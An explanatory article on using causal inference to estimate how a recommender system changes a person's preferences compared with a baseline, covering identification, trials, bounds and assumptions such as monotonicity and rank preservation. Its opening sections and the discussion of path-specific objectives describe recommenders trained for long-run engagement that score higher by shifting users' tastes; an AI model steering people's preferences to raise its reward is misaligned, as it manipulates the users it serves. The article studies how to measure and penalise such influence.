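# Identifying how a person's preferences would have changed without an AI system

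## The question and the causal language it needs

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show a person, usually by predicting what that person will click on or watch. Suppose a user of a video recommender watched cooking and football videos when she opened her account. A year later, she watches mostly political videos and says she enjoys them. How much of her taste for political videos did the system cause?

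The system may account for all of the change in her taste, or for none of it, perhaps because there was an election that year and her friends talked of little else. It may even have held her back, if without it she would have looked for political video herself and found stronger material. Her viewing history fits all three accounts. They differ on what her taste would have been at the end of that year without the system, and that version of the year never happened. The question therefore belongs to causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, and it is hard even by that field's standards.

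A company about to release a new recommender would like to measure how much it will change its users' preferences. The company could then penalize that change during training, as *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed. Some researchers want to go further and train systems that have no incentive to change users' preferences, for instance with objectives that count only the effects that bypass those preferences.

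The worry about incentives arises because companies increasingly train these systems to optimize for engagement over a long horizon. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people who hold them strongly click more. A system trained this way scores better if its users drift toward those tastes. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice. They tested their own method on simulated users, because there is no ground truth about real users' preferences to check an estimate against.

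### States, policies and potential outcomes

The *user state* is everything about a person that shapes later behavior, including preferences, beliefs, habits and mood. *Preferences* are the part of the user state that ranks options. In the model that Carroll and colleagues use, a user's preferences at a given moment are a list of numbers, and each video is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the value the user gets from watching the video. Her beliefs about what else is available to watch are also part of the user state and can change what she comes to like, but they are not preferences. The developer can't observe any of this directly and has only a log of what the system showed and what the user picked.

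A *policy* is the rule an AI system uses to choose what to show or say, given what it has recorded so far. In the opening question, "the system" means the whole policy as it ran over the year, rather than any one video. "Without the system" must mean under some other policy, called a baseline. Different baselines, such as no recommendations or random recommendations, may give different answers.

A *potential outcome* is the value a variable would take for one person under a stated policy or action. Let X be 1 if the user spends the year on the recommender and 0 if she spends it under the baseline, and let Y be 1 if she ends the year with a strong taste for political video and 0 otherwise. She has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), and the effect of the system on her is Y(1) − Y(0).

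Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set out two assumptions that connect these quantities to data a developer can record. Under *consistency*, the outcome we observe is the potential outcome for the policy that ran, so we observe Y(1) for a user on the recommender. This requires a well-defined treatment. "The effect of obesity on heart disease" doesn't meet that requirement, because people become obese in different ways, and a vague "without the system" fails for the same reason. Under *no interference*, a user's outcome depends only on her own treatment. This is doubtful for a social product, because if the recommender fills her friends' feeds with politics, she will hear about it from them even if she doesn't have an account.

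Potential outcomes name what we want to know. To reason about where they come from we need a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that fixes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise terms. For our user the smallest useful version has two equations:

- X ← f(U₁)
- Y ← g(X, U₂)

The noise terms U₁ and U₂ stand for everything about her and her circumstances that the equations leave out, including the election, the friends and her temperament. We represent an intervention by replacing the equation for X with a constant and leaving the other equation unchanged. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a potential outcome as the solution of the altered equations for one person's noise values, so Y(0) is the value of g at X = 0 and her own U₂.

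If we knew the equations, we could calculate the answer to even the opening question. We would infer her noise values from what happened to her, change the equation for X, and compute Y again. But nobody knows the equations. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that finding the exact mechanisms can be impossible in a complex system that involves people, and taste in video is surely such a case.

### Would unlimited data settle it?

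A quantity is *identified* if all models that fit the assumptions and the full data distribution give it the same value. The full data distribution is what a developer would learn from an infinitely long log of the kind already being kept. *Estimation* is the separate task of approximating an identified value from a finite log.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, keeps the two apart with a small example. Suppose some third variable Z affects both X and Y, and suppose nothing else does. Here Z might be whether the user already followed political accounts before she joined, which makes her both likelier to switch recommendations on and likelier to end up with the taste. A formula then gives the effect of setting X:

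P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summing over the values z of Z.

The formula averages how common the taste is at that value of X among people who followed political accounts and among people who did not, weighting each figure by the total number of people in that group. The identification result is that this formula exists. Computing it from ten thousand users, with a simple average or a neural network, is estimation, which becomes more accurate with more users.

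If the platform never recorded Z, the formula can't be computed, even with data from another billion users. Pearl's advice in that case is to stop the analysis and report failure. He also points out that even when Z is recorded, no pattern in the data can confirm or refute the claim that Z is the only common cause. The answer depends entirely on that claim. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), reports that many causal assumptions are untestable with the data at hand, and some with any data at all.

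### Three levels of causal question

*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) sorts causal questions into three levels, each needing more detailed information than the one below it. Pearl calls them seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing covers what a developer can read off the log, such as the share of users on the recommender who have the taste, P(Y = 1 | X = 1). Doing covers what would happen if we intervened, such as the share of users who would have the taste if we put everyone on the recommender. This is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where "do" means that we set X ourselves instead of observing who used the recommender. Imagining covers what would have happened to a particular person, given what did happen. For a user who was on the recommender and has the taste, the probability that she would have it without the recommender is P(Y(0) = 1 | X = 1,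 Y = 1). This is the question the subject began with.

In a worked medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the three levels lead to three quite different conclusions. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Doctors mostly give a drug to patients with a certain symptom, which only resistant patients show. Resistant patients who take the drug always survive, and non-resistant patients who take it always die.

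In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of the untreated. But only 25% would survive if everyone got the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. The apparent effect reverses because the doctors had been giving the drug to the people who would do well. At the third level, the drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died, and killed roughly nine in ten of the untreated patients who survived. So the doctors had been choosing rather well, which neither the raw survival rates nor the experiment would have shown. Similarly, if the people who switch on a recommender already lean toward politics, the log could show a strong link between recommendations and political taste even if the recommender puts the average person off politics.

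The difference between doing and imagining is easier to miss. Wang and colleagues use an example from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you call heads and lose. In general, calling heads or tails makes no difference, because each wins half the time. But you know from your loss that the coin landed tails, so calling tails would have won you $10,000. Likewise, we can learn something about what sort of person our user is from a year of her behavior, and a counterfactual answer has to use that information.

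Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, offer a test for which level a question belongs to. A question is about doing if its answer depends only on the separate population distributions of Y(1) and Y(0), as the average effect of a recommender does. It belongs to the third level if its answer depends on how Y(1) and Y(0) are related within the same people, or on one individual's missing outcome.

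### Why lower-level data fall short

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost never determine all the answers at a higher one. Data from seeing never determine all the answers about doing, because for every structural causal model there is another that matches it on all observational data but differs on the result of some intervention. Data from doing can determine all the answers about imagining in exceptional cases, such as a world without randomness in which Y simply copies X. These exceptions have measure zero, meaning that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being one of them.

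They add that the theorem concerns data without assumptions and is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. Much of the field consists of finding modest assumptions that make a particular quantity identifiable. The theorem also shows only that some higher-level question cannot be answered from lower-level data. Others may be answerable, so one has to check the quantity one cares about.

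Experiments generally cannot answer this question for our user. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) examine six standard counterfactual quantities. One is the probability of necessity, which is the chance that someone who had the treatment and the outcome would not have had the outcome without the treatment. Outside a negligible set of cases, experiments do not determine any of the six. Ibeling and Icard also prove that developers could not use experiments to verify an assumption strong enough to license all such inferences, however many samples they drew from every conceivable experiment.

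To show that a quantity is not identified, it is enough to find two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on all the data but disagree on the quantity. No statistical technique can then recover the quantity, because any technique gives the same answer for both models and must be wrong about at least one.

Without an experiment, a log can fit two models that imply different effects of a recommender. Suppose half the users with the recommender on have a certain taste, and so do half of those with it off. In one model, the recommender has no effect. In another, adapted from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of all people would pick up the taste from the recommender, but they all keep it switched off. Both models produce the same log, but if we switched the recommender on for everyone, half the population would have the taste under the first model and three quarters under the second.

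A randomized trial would tell those two apart. So let the platform run one, assigning people to the recommender or the baseline by a fair coin U₁, and let U₂ be a second fair coin that stands for temperament. Here are two models, one to a line:

- Model A: X ← U₁, Y ← U₂
- Model B: X ← U₁, Y ← 1 if X = U₂, otherwise 0

In model A, a person's temperament alone determines whether they have the taste. In model B, half of the people (U₂ = 1) pick up the taste only if they use the recommender, and the other half are contrarians who pick it up only if they don't.

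| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the taste among users on the recommender | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share with the taste among users on the baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share with the taste if everyone were on the recommender | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share with the taste if everyone were on the baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that a user on the recommender who has the taste would have lacked it on the baseline | 0 | 1 |

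Even with a perfect trial and a sample of any size, the system may have had nothing to do with the change in our user's preferences, or it may have caused all of it.

The same ambiguity can arise without Model B's strange picture of people and when the average effect isn't zero. Wu and Wang describe two groups of patients in which 40% survive without a treatment and 60% survive with it. In the first group the treatment saves 20% and harms nobody, while in the second it saves 50% and kills 30%. A trial in either group would show the same 20-point gain in survival. The probability that a treated survivor would have died without the treatment is the share saved divided by the share who survive with treatment, which is one third in the first group and five sixths in the second.

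Researchers are still working out how much extra information it takes to distinguish causal models that fit the same observed data but predict different results under intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) quantifies this requirement.

An assumption can also separate model A from model B. Suppose we assume that the recommender never puts anyone off politics, so that Y(1) is at least as large as Y(0) for every person. Statisticians call this monotonicity. It rules out the contrarians, and therefore model B. Since the trial found no average effect, the recommender must then have changed nobody's taste, including our user's. But the trial results fit both models equally well, so the justification for monotonicity would have to come from outside the trial.

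## What "without the AI system" can mean

The randomized trial that failed to distinguish models A and B assigned half its users to "the baseline", but nobody specified what those users did during the year. Until someone specifies this, Y(0) is undefined and no method can estimate it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that any claim that an AI system influenced a person needs a baseline. Theirs is an inaction policy, which does nothing at every step. On their definition, a system influences someone's preferences if it makes any path those preferences might take more or less likely than it would be under inaction. The definition is precise once inaction is specified, but they acknowledge that this is hard to do in practice. A video app that does nothing could show a blank screen, a search box or yesterday's feed,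 and people would respond differently to each.

According to *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), before measuring a causal effect an auditor should specify the intervention, the outcome, and a rule that turns the outcome into a single number. For our user, the outcome might be her taste for political video at the end of the year, and the rule might be the difference in that taste between two groups of people. The phrase "without the system" does not specify the intervention.

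### The candidates

Many researchers have studied whether social media algorithms amplify some kinds of content. According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, the most common baseline in these studies is a reverse-chronological feed, which lists the newest posts first. Other studies compare a recommender with a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. Researchers disagree about which comparison is right.

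If the baseline is no system at all, our user would spend her hours on the app some other way, perhaps reading newspapers, using a rival platform or seeing more of her friends. The platform's log is of little use here, because it ends when she leaves. Researchers would have to take the app away from a random group of people, perhaps by paying them to stay off it, and follow them by other means, such as surveys. Comparing users with people who never signed up is easier but less trustworthy, since the two groups probably differed to begin with.

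Under a random recommender, she stays on the app and picks from a handful of random videos. A company can easily collect data on this baseline by serving random lists to a small share of users and logging what they pick. Doing this for a year would be harder, because many users would presumably leave and the ones who stayed would be unusual.

The baseline could also be an older policy that the company trusts, such as a chronological feed or the recommender from before a redesign. She would still spend time on the app, but would see what the old policy showed her. The company already has logs of that policy, but they come from a different year with different news. The company would learn more by keeping a random group of users on the old policy while everyone else moves to the new one. The old policy influenced people too, so it may not deserve that trust.

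*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) would call any of these a *policy baseline*. The paper aims to train systems that have no incentive to control a *delicate state*, a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Its main example is a user's preferences. To use a policy baseline, a designer chooses a default policy and works out how preferences would evolve under it. The paper considers this the most principled choice, but it requires a simulation good enough to show what would have happened.

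For designers without such a simulation, they suggest two shortcuts. One is a *state baseline*, an assumed rule for how preferences change from one moment to the next. In their simulated recommender, the rule was that each user's preference for her favorite type of article grows slightly stronger at every step. Any policy baseline implies such a rule if we average over the policy's possible actions. But a designer can also write a rule that no real policy would produce, and the rule doesn't specify what the user does with her time. Repeated surveys of people's tastes could supply a realistic rule, although it would matter whether the respondents were using recommenders themselves.

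The other shortcut is a *fixed state*, which freezes preferences at their starting value. It needs only one measurement, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it where the designer can record that value and expects little change. This baseline doesn't need to specify what the user does instead of using the system, because it assumes her preferences don't respond to anything. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used frozen preferences as one of their reference points but called the idea "very crude", because people routinely change without any interference. The error is largest for people who were going to change anyway. If a fifteen-year-old joins the app, comparing her preferences at twenty with a frozen baseline would wrongly attribute the effects of growing up to the recommender.

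Farquhar and colleagues also require that, for all three kinds of baseline, the baseline preferences not depend, even indirectly, on the action the designer is judging. Suppose a company estimates its drift rule from people who currently use its recommender. The rule then includes the recommender's influence, so if the recommender pushes everyone toward politics, a drift toward politics will look normal. If the designer uses the preferences the current system produces as the baseline, the result is ordinary training, in which the system can score higher by changing its users' preferences.

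### Natural preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) look for a baseline that allows for ordinary change. They define a *natural preference shift* as the way preferences would evolve in an idealized "omniscient" user, who has direct access to all content, can take all of it in, and has full control over how her own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data from omniscient people, so they substitute an ordinary user who picks from random lists. They reason that random lists at least remove the recommender's control. A recommender that chooses what to show can, for instance, change a user's beliefs about what other content exists.

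But the substitution doesn't give the user that control. The omniscient user could watch only football if she wanted to, whereas our user, shown random lists, might wait weeks for a good match and lose interest in football as a result. The paper also describes the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender, but a person without a recommender is in a different situation again, because she can still search for a match or ask a friend.

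Random content is also an exposure that can change preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and users start near 130 degrees. Under random lists they drift toward 80 degrees, while a recommender trained for long-run engagement drives them toward 270. The drift toward 80 degrees occurs because the simulated users have to pick something from every list and move toward preferences that they expect to be easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues admit that the forced choice is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to pick nothing.

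Farquhar and colleagues also find some preference drift under a random policy, in a simulation where users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Both teams built these tendencies into their simulated users, so neither simulation is evidence about real people. But if real people come to like what they see, even slightly, a random feed will change their preferences too.

The contents of a random feed depend on the catalogue. In the 2022 paper, a random list has the same mix of content as the whole platform, and the simulated platform, unlike real ones, has equal amounts of everything. If a third of a real platform's videos are about gaming, so is a third of the random feed, and creators may have made many of those videos because an earlier recommender promoted them.

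So "natural" is a misleading name for this baseline. Its one real advantage is that a company can run a random recommender exactly as specified. Carroll and colleagues treat the baseline as only one entry on an incomplete list of "safe shifts". They use it only to flag policies for a closer look, and expect it to flag some harmless ones. A baseline also doesn't show what would be good for people. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues points out that preferences may develop badly without AI, and that helping people change may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

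### Several versions of one treatment

Removing the system avoids the problem with random content, but people without the system do many different things. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. It violates the consistency assumption that Wang and colleagues set out, because a person's taste without the recommender could take several values, depending on what they did instead.

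Suppose a company takes its recommender away from 100 randomly chosen users and looks at them a year later. The figures are invented.

| What they do instead | Users | Of these, how many have a strong taste for political video |
|---|---|---|
| Read newspapers | 50 | 10 |
| Join a rival platform | 30 | 18 |
| Neither | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 30 |

Among users who keep the recommender, 40 in 100 have the political taste, so the recommender adds 10 percentage points. Suppose the rival platform closes, its 30 users turn to newspapers, and newspapers affect them as they affect other readers. Then 18 in 100 would have the taste without the recommender, so the recommender would add 22 points, although its code is the same. If everyone without the recommender went to the rival instead, and the rate there stayed the same, the recommender would reduce political taste by 20 points.

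The trial still correctly measures the effect of taking the recommender away from these users in that year and letting them do as they like, which may be what a regulator considering a ban wants to know. But it doesn't measure the effect of the recommender compared with newspapers. Looking only at the 50 newspaper readers won't help, because they may differ from the people who chose the rival. The company would have to assign the alternatives at random too. For our user, we would also need to know which alternative she would have chosen.

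Taking the recommender away from one person also differs from taking it away from everyone. Sharma and colleagues treat a change in the recommendations a user receives and a change in other users' data as separate interventions. If the platform closes for everyone, the user's friends also change, and they affect her.

### Four target quantities

Even with a baseline fixed, we still have to say whose preferences we want to know and from what date. Let u_t(b) be a person's preferences at time t if baseline b had run from her first day, let T be the present, and let E stand for an average over people. There are four targets to keep apart:

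- The population's average trajectory, E[u_t(b)].
- The average for people with given recorded traits, E[u_t(b) | V = v]. Here V is something the company recorded before the system could affect it, such as a user's age when she joined.
- The future of an existing user under a new policy. This is what her preferences will be at some time after T if the new policy takes over today, given her log so far.
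- One user's past, replayed from the first day. This is u_t(b) for times up to T, given her log under the system that in fact ran.

The first two are averages, which can hide differences between people. The definition of influence in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues has the same weakness because it compares probabilities under two policies. By that definition, model B would show no influence unless temperament was part of the starting state. Recorded traits help only if they separate the contrarians from everyone else.

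The third and fourth targets are easy to confuse because both concern one user and use her log. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues separated them because earlier policies have already changed existing users. Suppose the recommender pushed our user to an extreme position during her first year. A forecast of how her preferences would develop from today under a random feed starts from that position and may well stay near it. A new policy that keeps her there will look harmless by comparison. Replaying her history from the first day lets us see the earlier influence.

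The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues resembles the third target. It is how the user's preferences would evolve from her current state if the default policy took over now, so the comparison restarts with each new decision. This suits their purpose of removing the incentive to cause further change, but it can't measure how much of our user's present taste the system caused.

For the replay, the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues works with the whole user state, z, and uses this formula:

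P(z_t(b) | log) = Σ P(z_t(b) | z₀) P(z₀ | log), summing over the possible starting states z₀.

The formula uses all her later behavior to infer what she was like on the first day, then simulates the baseline from there, averaging over whatever might have happened to her afterwards. Suppose she lost her job in March for reasons unrelated to the recommender. A full counterfactual trajectory would keep the job loss and change only the policy. The formula mixes futures in which she lost her job with futures in which she kept it, so the result describes people who started out like her more than it describes her.

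The obstacles below affect the four targets differently. All four require some way of inferring preferences, since preferences show only through behavior or reports. The system reacts to the user, which is a problem for the first three targets when we work from logs, but a trial can avoid it by choosing at random which policy runs. The problem remains for the fourth, because the system shaped our only record of the user's year. The fourth also requires inferring a history that never happened. The third raises the same difficulty if we want the difference between two futures for the same person and not just a forecast of each.

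A developer who uses a baseline faces a further obstacle. The training objective of Farquhar and colleagues combines the preferences a user would have had under the default policy with the rest of a world in which the system acted differently. Knowing each world separately is not enough to evaluate this combination, because it depends on facts about both worlds jointly.

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 depends on the fourth target. At each step of training, it compares a simulated user's preferences with those the same user would have had under a safe policy. Sharma and colleagues observe that auditors of recommenders seldom discuss counterfactual measures because the quantities are hard, perhaps impossible, to obtain.

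## Why one person's other history is never observed

The recommender's effect on our user is Y(1) − Y(0), but she spent the year on the recommender, so we observe only Y(1). If she had spent it on the baseline, we would observe only Y(0). In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Because of this problem, even a randomized trial generally can't determine a person's missing outcome, as Wu, Li and colleagues point out in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025).

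If a person spent last year using a recommender, better measurement can't show how her tastes would have changed without it, because she never lived that year without it. Taking the recommender away now wouldn't show this either, since she would start from whatever tastes she had after a year of using it.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

Random assignment solves a different problem, confounding. Lattimore and Ong (2018), in *A Primer on Causal Analysis*, explain that when chance alone decides who gets a treatment, nothing can influence both the treatment and the outcome. The two groups may still differ by luck, which makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. In practice, some users would go back to the app against their assignment or drop out of the study, and if they differ from the rest, confounding returns. But suppose everyone complies, nobody drops out and the sample is very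 large.

At the end of the year, 60% of users on the recommender have a strong taste for political video, compared with 40% of those on the baseline. How many people have the taste only because of the system?

Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, handle questions like this by sorting people according to how they would respond to each policy. With two policies and a yes-or-no taste, there are four types of people:

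- a share *a* would have the taste under either policy
- a share *n* would have it under neither
- a share *w* would have it only with the system
- a share *q* would have it only without the system

The trial gives two equations, and the shares must add up to one:

- a + w = 0.6
- a + q = 0.4
- a + n + w + q = 1

That is three equations for four unknowns. Solving them in terms of q gives a = 0.4 − q, n = 0.4 − q and w = 0.2 + q. No share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.4, and w lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

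If q is 0, 100 people divide up like this:

| | Taste on the baseline | No taste on the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste on the recommender | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| No taste on the recommender | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

If q is 0.4, they divide up like this:

| | Taste on the baseline | No taste on the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste on the recommender | 0 | 60 | 60 |
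| No taste on the recommender | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The trial measures only the totals, which are the same in both tables. Our user uses the recommender and has the taste, so she belongs in the top row. The chance that she needed the system to acquire it is w divided by 0.6, which is one third in the first table and 1 in the second. Any value in between is also possible.

Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, use a general version of these limits, called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If p₁ is the share of people with the taste on the recommender and p₀ is the share with it on the baseline, the share who would have it on both is at least p₁ + p₀ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₁ and p₀. The bounds are sharp, meaning that each one is the true share in some population consistent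 with the trial, so no analysis of these percentages alone can narrow the range.

The range depends on the size of the effect. If 90% had the taste on the recommender and 10% on the baseline, the chance that our user would not have the taste without the system would be at least eight in nine. If the figures were 52% and 50%, the chance could be anywhere from 4% to 96%. We can come close to answering the question about an individual from a trial when the effect is overwhelming, but we learn almost nothing about her when the effect is small and the taste is common.

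Information about users from before the trial can also narrow the range. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*, prove that computing the bounds within groups of similar people and then averaging them never gives a wider range than computing them for everyone at once. Suppose half of the users followed political accounts before they joined. Of these users, 90% have the taste on the recommender and 70% on the baseline. In the other half, 30% have it on the recommender and 10% on the baseline. The overall figures are still 60% and 40%, but now w must lie between 20% and 30% in each group, so the chance for a user with the taste is between one third and one half. If we know that our user did not follow political accounts, her chance is at least two thirds. Combining the trial with ordinary logs can sometimes narrow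 the range further.

Where the truth lies within the range depends on why people respond as they do. Balke and Pearl give the example of Ann and Bob, who are often invited to the same parties. Bob goes 90% of the time when Ann goes, and stays away 90% of the time when she stays away. Suppose neither came tonight, and we want to know the probability that Bob would have come if Ann had. If he misses parties she attends because he is sometimes ill or busy, the probability is 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, it is 100%, because his absence tonight shows that he isn't angry. Attendance records can't show which explanation is right, because both are consistent with the same attendance rates.

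Even if we knew all four shares exactly, we would know only the probability that our user is of each type. Wu and Wang stress that such shares describe groups and do not reveal any one person's type. In the first table, the system changed the outcome for 20 of the 60 people in the top row, but we cannot tell from the trial which 20.

### Pairing whole histories

A yes-or-no taste at the end of the year is much simpler than a counterfactual trajectory. Suppose the platform measures everyone's taste each month, giving each person a path of twelve numbers. The trial then gives the distribution of paths on the recommender and the distribution on the baseline, but it doesn't show which path each person would have had in the other condition.

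Suppose a trial finds that with the recommender, half of the users show a steady rise in their taste for politics and half show a spike that soon fades, while on the baseline, half stay flat and half rise slowly. One user with the recommender rose steadily. She might otherwise have stayed flat, in which case the system caused her whole rise, or she might have risen slowly anyway, in which case the system only sped it up. The steady risers may also be a mix of both kinds. If there were ten equally common paths under each condition instead of two, there would be more than 3.6 million ways to match them one to one, and the trial's results would be consistent with all of them.

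Measuring people more often gives a finer picture of each world, but every measurement after the first day comes from only one of them. Only what we know about people from before the trial links the two worlds. The rest of the pairing depends on assumptions about people.

### Monotonicity

Monotonicity, which ruled out the contrarians of model B, is the assumption that the system never moves anyone the other way. In Balke and Pearl's party example, the equivalent assumption is that Bob is never spiteful. In the trial, monotonicity means that q is 0, so the first table is the right one. Exactly 20% of people then have the taste only because of the system, and our user, who has the taste, has a one in three chance of being one of them.

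Assuming monotonicity gives one third, the lowest value the trial allows, and so attributes the least responsibility to the recommender. The assumption therefore isn't neutral, though a company may find it natural.

We can also easily imagine someone who violates monotonicity. A man joins with a moderate interest in politics. The recommender detects this and fills his feed with furious arguments, and by spring he can't stand the subject. On the baseline, he would have kept reading a weekly column and come to enjoy it. If 5% of users are like him, w rises from 20% to 25%, and our user's chance rises from 33% to 42%. A few exceptions therefore have a limited effect on the estimate, but we would need some idea of how few there are. The trial could refute monotonicity by showing that fewer people had the taste on the recommender than on the baseline, but it can't confirm that monotonicity holds.

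One weaker assumption, which Wu and Wang report is often reasonable, is that a person's two outcomes are positively associated. Here, people who would have the taste on the baseline would be more likely than others to have it on the recommender. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of people would have the taste under both policies. With a positive association the share is larger, which lowers the upper limit on w from 60% to 36%.

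Kawakami and Tian study two other assumptions. *Comonotonicity* means that if Alice would have a stronger taste than Beth on the baseline, Alice would not have a weaker taste than Beth on the recommender. For a yes-or-no taste, this requires only that the system either never removes the taste or never creates it, and the trial shows which. *Countercomonotonicity* means that the order reverses, so Alice would not have a stronger taste than Beth on the recommender. They suggest this could happen when a treatment mostly helps those who would otherwise do badly, as a remedial class might.

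All of these assumptions fit the trial perfectly, but they lead to different conclusions:

| Assumption | Share with the taste only because of the system | Chance that a user with the taste needed the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% to 60% | 1/3 to 1 |
| Association is positive or zero | 20% to 36% | 1/3 to 3/5 |
| Outcomes are unrelated | 36% | 3/5 |
| Monotonicity or comonotonicity | 20% | 1/3 |
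| Countercomonotonicity | 60% | 1 |

Wu and Wang note that when taste comes in degrees, monotonicity generally doesn't determine how each user's two outcomes pair up. Suppose that on the baseline half of the users have a taste of 0 and half have a taste of 1, while on the recommender half have a taste of 1 and half have a taste of 2. The system may have moved everyone up by one step, or it may have moved the users at 0 to 2 and left the others at 1. Both cases satisfy monotonicity because nobody's taste falls. But a user with a taste of 1 on the recommender would have had a taste of 0 on the baseline in the first case and 1 in the second.

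### Rank preservation

For tastes that come in degrees, researchers often assume *rank preservation*, which means that everyone would hold the same place in the order of tastes in both worlds. Wu and colleagues show that this is enough to determine an individual's missing outcome, provided that the data already determine the distribution of tastes in each world, as they do in a trial. Let F₁ and F₀ be the functions that turn a taste into its percentile on the recommender and on the baseline. Then a user with taste y₁ on the recommender would have had this taste on the baseline:

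y₀ = F₀⁻¹(F₁(y₁))

Suppose our user scores 80 on a scale of political taste, which puts her at the 90th percentile of users her age on the recommender. On the baseline, the 90th percentile for that age is 55, so she would have scored 55, and the system added 25 points.

Earlier results assumed that a person's noise term takes the same value in both worlds and that taste rises or falls steadily with it. Wu and colleagues let the noise differ between the worlds as long as people stay in the same order, which they describe as only slightly weaker than the earlier assumptions.

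Rank preservation can fail because people differ in how easily a recommender influences them. For example, a woman who follows politics closely and ignores recommendations has a stronger taste for politics on the baseline than a man who has little interest in it and watches whatever plays next. After a year on the recommender, his taste may be stronger than hers. If worries about recommenders are justified, many people are like him, and rank preservation is least believable where the system changes people most.

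Researchers disagree about how plausible rank preservation is. Sun and Zhang call it plausible in many real problems once the analysis accounts for all the relevant traits. Kawakami and Tian call it quite restrictive. They find comonotonicity, which is the same assumption when tastes vary continuously, most believable if the two treatments differ only in intensity, dose or delivery. By that standard, the assumption is more believable when comparing a feed with ten political videos a day to one with five than when comparing a recommender to no recommender.

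Coarse data cause a further difficulty. If a taste is recorded only as yes or no, we know only that our user ranks somewhere in the top 60%. On the baseline only the top 40% have the taste, so she may or may not be among them. Kawakami and Tian therefore use comonotonicity to determine facts about the population, such as how much the system's effect varies from person to person, and caution that it doesn't generally determine one person's missing outcome.

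Rank preservation also can't always be extended to trajectories by matching our user's rank month by month. Suppose that on the recommender she is near the top in June and near the bottom in December, while on the baseline everyone keeps the same rank all year. Matching by month would give her a baseline path that falls from top to bottom, which nobody on the baseline follows. The trial therefore shows that ranks can't be the same in both worlds every month. If the rank histories had looked alike in both groups, the trial wouldn't have ruled out the assumption, but people could still have swapped places between the worlds.

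### One-to-one equations

A structural causal model could answer our question if we could work out a person's noise value from her record. We can do this if the equations are *one-to-one*, meaning that under any given policy each noise value leads to a different outcome. We then solve the recommender equation for her noise value and put that value into the baseline equation.

This means that two users who would behave differently on the baseline can't have identical records on the recommender. A yes-or-no taste doesn't meet this condition, because there are four types of people, defined by their taste with and without the recommender, but only two outcomes to observe. A detailed record of a whole year comes closer, because fewer people share the same one. But two people can still watch the same political videos all year, one because she volunteers for a party and would have found them anyway,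 the other because he never turns autoplay off. Their records would match even though their histories without the system would differ.

Even if the equations are one-to-one, the data may not determine them. When the outcome is a single number, it is enough to assume also that the outcome rises with the noise under both policies, which gives the same answer as rank preservation. When the outcome consists of several numbers, as in a trajectory, "rises" has no obvious meaning. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, trace the difficulty to rotation.

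For example, suppose we score each user's taste for politics and football, with zero as the average, and plot each user as a point on a plane. The points form the same round cloud with the recommender and in the baseline. In one model, the recommender changes nobody. In another, moving a person from the recommender to the baseline rotates her point a quarter turn around the center. Both models are one-to-one and leave the cloud unchanged. But for a user at (2, 0), who loves politics and has an average taste for football, the first model gives a baseline taste of (2, 0), while the second gives (0, 2), making her a football fan with an average taste for politics.

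De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues choose among such models with a rule from the mathematics of *optimal transport*. For each policy, they use the equation that carries the noise values to the observed outcomes with the least total squared movement. Under some smoothness conditions only one equation does this, so the rule always gives an answer. They describe the rule as a version of rank preservation for outcomes with several parts. In the football example, it selects the model in which nobody changes. That may well be the more believable model, but the rule would select it even if the other model were true.

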